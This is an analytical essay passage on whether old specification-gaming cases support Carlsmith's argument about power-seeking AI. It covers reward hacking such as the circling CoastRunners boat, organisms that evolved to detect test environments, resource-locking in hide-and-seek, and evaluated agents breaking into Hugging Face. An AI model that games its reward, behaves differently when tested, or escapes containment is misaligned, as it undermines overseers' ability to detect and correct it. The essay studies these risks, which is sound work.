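The old cases show that optimizers can find gaps in their specifications. One well-documented exploit would be enough to show this, and there are dozens, from several kinds of algorithm.

The old examples partly support the claim that designers can't close every gap. Capable people tried to write good scores and missed something, so designers often can't close every gap in advance. But the argument also needs a gap that stays open in a system people are using, and the examples are weaker evidence for that, since most of the experimenters in Lehman and colleagues' collection eventually got what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is better evidence of a permanent difficulty, because it rules out a general guarantee for any proxy simpler than the true reward.

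The old cases provide little evidence about stronger optimizers, because nearly all of them involve only one optimizer at one strength. For example, OpenAI didn't report what a weaker or stronger agent did in CoastRunners. Evidence about stronger optimizers has to come from experiments that vary the optimizer, such as the highway study by Pan and colleagues, and the results of those experiments are mixed.

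The old cases provide almost no evidence about serious harm that people fail to correct. For example, the boat that caught fire was in a browser game, and the researchers saw it happen.

### Carlsmith's use of the boat race

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful versions of the larger argument. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, persuasion or military strategy. He makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

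- Building such systems will become possible and affordable.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
- Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage.
- Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
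- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

His discussion of why such systems would be hard to build safely includes the boat race, the robot hand that fooled its judge, and an agent that tampered with blocks because their positions affected its reward for picking up apples. He follows Krakovna and colleagues' version of the boat race, in which the boat is rewarded for green blocks.

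Carlsmith concedes that such examples are generally easy to fix in fairly weak systems that face a limited range of situations. He uses them to illustrate a mechanism, but he expects the problem to get worse for a separate reason. Advanced AI is useful largely because it can find solutions that people wouldn't think of, and if its objective leaves out something people care about, the same ability makes it hard to predict how a solution will go wrong.

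This is a good reason to expect prediction to get harder, but it doesn't show how much harder, or whether people's ability to check solutions will improve at the same rate. Carlsmith himself suggests using safer AI systems to help with oversight.

He also separates misaligned behaviour from dangerous behaviour. In his example, an AI controls an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain computing resources or stop anyone from switching it off. The circling boat is at most a harmless example of this kind of misaligned behaviour.

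Carlsmith's argument that a flawed objective could lead to a struggle for control relies on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that systems planning in pursuit of flawed objectives will by default seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He presents this as an empirical claim and says it is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise separates the claim that some systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power. The boat example is relevant only to the claim about goals.

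Carlsmith cites one old case that bears on power. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, and rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. The seekers then used a ramp to get over the barrier, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room.

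The agents learned to control resources because this helped them win. But as Carlsmith notes, nobody was trying to discourage this, and the setup seems to have been designed to find out whether agents would learn to use tools. It is also unclear how much the agents planned. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering without rewarding it directly, but not that the behavior would survive attempts to remove it through training.

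He also cites Ofria's organisms as a rudimentary example of a system that manipulates a safety test. He quotes a description of them evolving "to recognize when they were in the test environment", and *Specification Gaming Examples* uses the same words. But selection alone produced this behavior, so the experiment is a much better model of a developer who tests many versions of a system and keeps whichever pass than of an AI that understands its situation and deliberately misleads its testers.

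### Was the boat misaligned or just incompetent?

Philosophers have used the boat to argue that misalignment already exists. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may be trying to win and failing, so a bad result alone doesn't show that a system has the wrong goal. The boat seems different because finding the sequence of turns that kept hitting three targets looks at least as hard as racing around the course. A weaker agent might have missed the lagoon and raced instead. They infer that the boat failed because of its goal rather than a lack of ability.

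This infers too much about what the agent could have done from what it learned. Training never rewarded the agent for finishing, so the final network may have been unable to complete a lap. The same algorithm could perhaps have produced a good racer under another reward, but that would be a capability of the algorithm, not of the trained network. The claim that a weaker agent would have raced is also a guess, since OpenAI reported no comparison with one.

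The argument deliberately defines a goal loosely, so that a system has one whenever describing it that way helps people predict or control what it does. By that standard, the boat plainly had a goal other than racing. But a thermostat has a goal too, so we can infer very little from this about whether a more capable system would resist attempts to correct its goal.

In the same argument, the boat and chatbots that make false or offensive statements are evidence that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to remedy, and that it arises under different training methods. The argument also includes a prediction that these problems will get worse as systems become more capable. The boat supports the claim about prediction, and the evolved creatures add to the evidence that the training method doesn't matter much. But the boat's misbehavior was easy to detect and OpenAI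 reported no attempt to fix it, so the example doesn't support the claims about detection or remedies.

The exploit might have gone unnoticed if the targets had been spread so that the highest-scoring route finished the race slowly, with detours. The researchers would have seen a mediocre racer and might have blamed its ability instead of its reward. Krakovna's rule of listing only clear hacks excludes such cases, so the exploits that would be most worrying in a deployed system are the least likely to appear on the public list.

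Under the philosophical argument, greater capability can also help. A chatbot may make false statements because it hasn't generalized well from people's ratings. A better learner might follow those ratings more reliably, though it would also learn the raters' mistakes more reliably.

### What the list leaves out

*Specification Gaming Examples* gives a title, a description, any video, and the sources for each exploit. It doesn't record how many runs produced the exploit, how many similar projects produced none, or what happened after a repair. A list of sixty exploits would look the same whether they came from 600 projects (a rate of 10%) or 60,000 (0.1%).

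An exploit also had to be interesting enough for someone to write down. At least a dozen entries in the list come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which was a selection of surprising cases, so citing both counts some of the same evidence twice.

Some entries may not be examples of specification gaming. One describes an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* that learned to make a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. According to a note in brackets, the reappearing key may be an intended feature of the game, in which case the agent was just playing well.

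Other entries have weak sources or questionable classifications:

- The only original source for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors there, is its owner's tweet. The story is plausible, but a reader can't check how he trained it.
- The bicycle entry repeats the mistaken version in which the agent circles the goal.
- Thompson's evolved circuit is on the list although it did exactly what he asked.

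The claim that optimizers find gaps still holds despite these doubts. Without the doubtful entries, the list would still include CoastRunners, Sims's creatures and Krčah's jumpers, which the experimenters reported themselves. The doubts do weaken the argument from sheer numbers, because a long list makes gaming look frequent without showing that it is.

A low rate would not settle the question of risk either. If people rely on $N$ systems, each has a probability $p$ of containing a serious exploit, and checks miss a fraction $m$ of those, then the expected number of serious exploits in use is

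$$N\,p\,m.$$

If 10,000 systems each have a 1% chance of a serious exploit, and checks miss one in twenty, we should expect five serious exploits to go undetected. The list of old examples shows only that exploits can happen, and most of those listed weren't serious. Booth and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how likely exploits are, though only for a toy task.

### Exploits that somebody noticed

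Carlsmith wanted to answer objections that critics, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel, had raised since the early arguments about AI risk. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI capabilities grow gradually, people have a much better chance of correcting problems as they come up. He also expected that making systems capable and giving them the right goals would tend to go together. And he pointed out that engineers don't pick designs at random, so they aren't likely to end up with a destructive system just because many are possible.

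Developers noticed almost every exploit on record during development, where it wasted some time and did no other harm. Sims noticed that his creatures were growing tall and falling over instead of walking, so he changed the test, and his later creatures walked. The NERO developers fixed the wall-climbing bug. Anyone who uses these cases as warnings has to explain why the same process of noticing and fixing won't work later.

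The apparently high rate of detection is partly a result of selection, though. Public lists include only exploits that somebody noticed, so they would show complete detection whether developers caught 99% of exploits or 10%.

Researchers could estimate how many exploits they miss by having two people search the same systems independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 exploits and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 20 are also 40% of all the exploits, there are about 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 38, so they missed about 12. The estimate will be too low if some exploits are hard for everyone to spot.

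Carlsmith replies that future systems might differ from the old ones. People learned to make planes and rockets safe partly through crashes, and each crash did limited damage. An engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can keep spreading, and he thinks a capable system seeking power would be more like the virus, so people could safely make far fewer mistakes. He also argues that, other things being equal, a system that can predict the consequences of its actions will do fewer of the things that get it caught, though people may also get better at catching it.

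The boat and the creatures support neither reply. Taken alone, they favour Garfinkel, since they show trial and error working on systems that weren't aware of being watched. His optimism depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for people to learn from each failure, and on systems not concealing their failures. The old cases can't test either condition. Recent language models that reason about their tests are better evidence on concealment.

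### Games and real deployment

Games and simulations also lack the safeguards that apply to commercial products. Nobody had bought the boat, no regulator had to approve it, and nothing depended on whether it finished the race, so the researchers could let it circle and publish the video. A company that sells a machine has customers, competitors and legal liability, so it has good reason to look for faults before release and to withdraw a product that misbehaves.

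Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He gives an example, which he thinks he heard from Garfinkel, in which bad proxies make it difficult to give house-cleaning robots the right objectives. We should then expect companies to struggle to make a profit from the robots, rather than expect the robots to kill many cats. Carlsmith also points to Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes cost it about \$20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. According to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said in 2023 that customers and regulators would exert "huge pressures to get rid of unaligned AI systems".

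The objection is right that exploits in games overstate the problem for products. The exploit rate in a project where nobody tried to prevent exploits is weak evidence of the rate in a project where exploits would lose a company money.

But commercial pressure works against faults that people can see, such as a robot killing a cat. Carlsmith worries more about systems that behave well enough to be useful and profitable but have faults that stay hidden until they face a situation that testing didn't cover. Boeing sold its plane despite having strong incentives to prevent the crashes.

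Customers may also not want to remove an exploit that benefits them. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that designed fleets for a war game in which every player had a trillion credits to spend. It won the competition two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for instance by spending the money on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. This served the person who entered the program very well, and only the organisers, who presumably wanted a contest between plausible fleets, had reason to complain.

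A similar case is a recommendation system that keeps users engaged with extremist material, which Rudner and Toner give as an example of a subtle failure. The system succeeds by the company's measure, but much of the harm falls on other people. Pressure from regulators could still lead the company to fix the system, but pressure from its customers, who are often advertisers, may discourage a fix.

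The boundary between testing and deployment is also less secure than the objection assumes. Carlsmith warned in 2021 about "unintentional deployment", in which a system gains influence outside its test environment although nobody chose to release it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation. Companies detected and responded to this serious incident within days, so it supports the worry about containment more than the one about permanent loss of control.

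Researchers who all had access to the old exploits still disagree widely about the risks from future systems. Transformer reports that in an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others put it above 95%.

### If the mistakes were the designers' own

Someone who accepts the designer-error reading may think it rules out any inference from the old examples to future systems. If people caused every exploit by writing or choosing a bad score, the examples would be evidence only about people.

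However, the inference depends on whether the exploits keep happening, not on who caused them, and designers have kept making the same kinds of mistake. In 2016 the boat circled for points much as the bicycle had in 1998, and Krčah's jumpers scored by falling over, as Sims's towers had some fourteen years earlier.

How often specification mistakes recur depends on why designers make them. If the cause is ignorance or carelessness, better training and checklists should reduce them. If the cause is the conditions that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, such as imperfect sensors and goals that are hard to measure, even careful designers will keep making them. And if the error rate halves while the number of systems in use grows tenfold, there will still be five times as many exploits.

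The designer-error reading does weaken the inference in one respect. A scoring mistake doesn't evade the engineers looking for it. The boat didn't work against the researchers watching it, and Sims's towers didn't resist when he changed the test. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist removal. If future exploits are all like the old ones, they will be ordinary engineering hazards. They could still do serious harm where the stakes are high and checks are poor, but people could correct them once they were found.

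Whether future exploits will be like that depends on the system that receives the faulty objective, and we can learn little about this from the old cases. A designer could make the same mistake with a boat agent and with a system that plans, understands its situation and can act outside its test environment. Carlsmith's argument requires only that the system has a flawed objective and is capable enough to benefit from power. He allows that the flaw may come from a badly chosen proxy, or from training on a good measure that still produces a system with some other goal.
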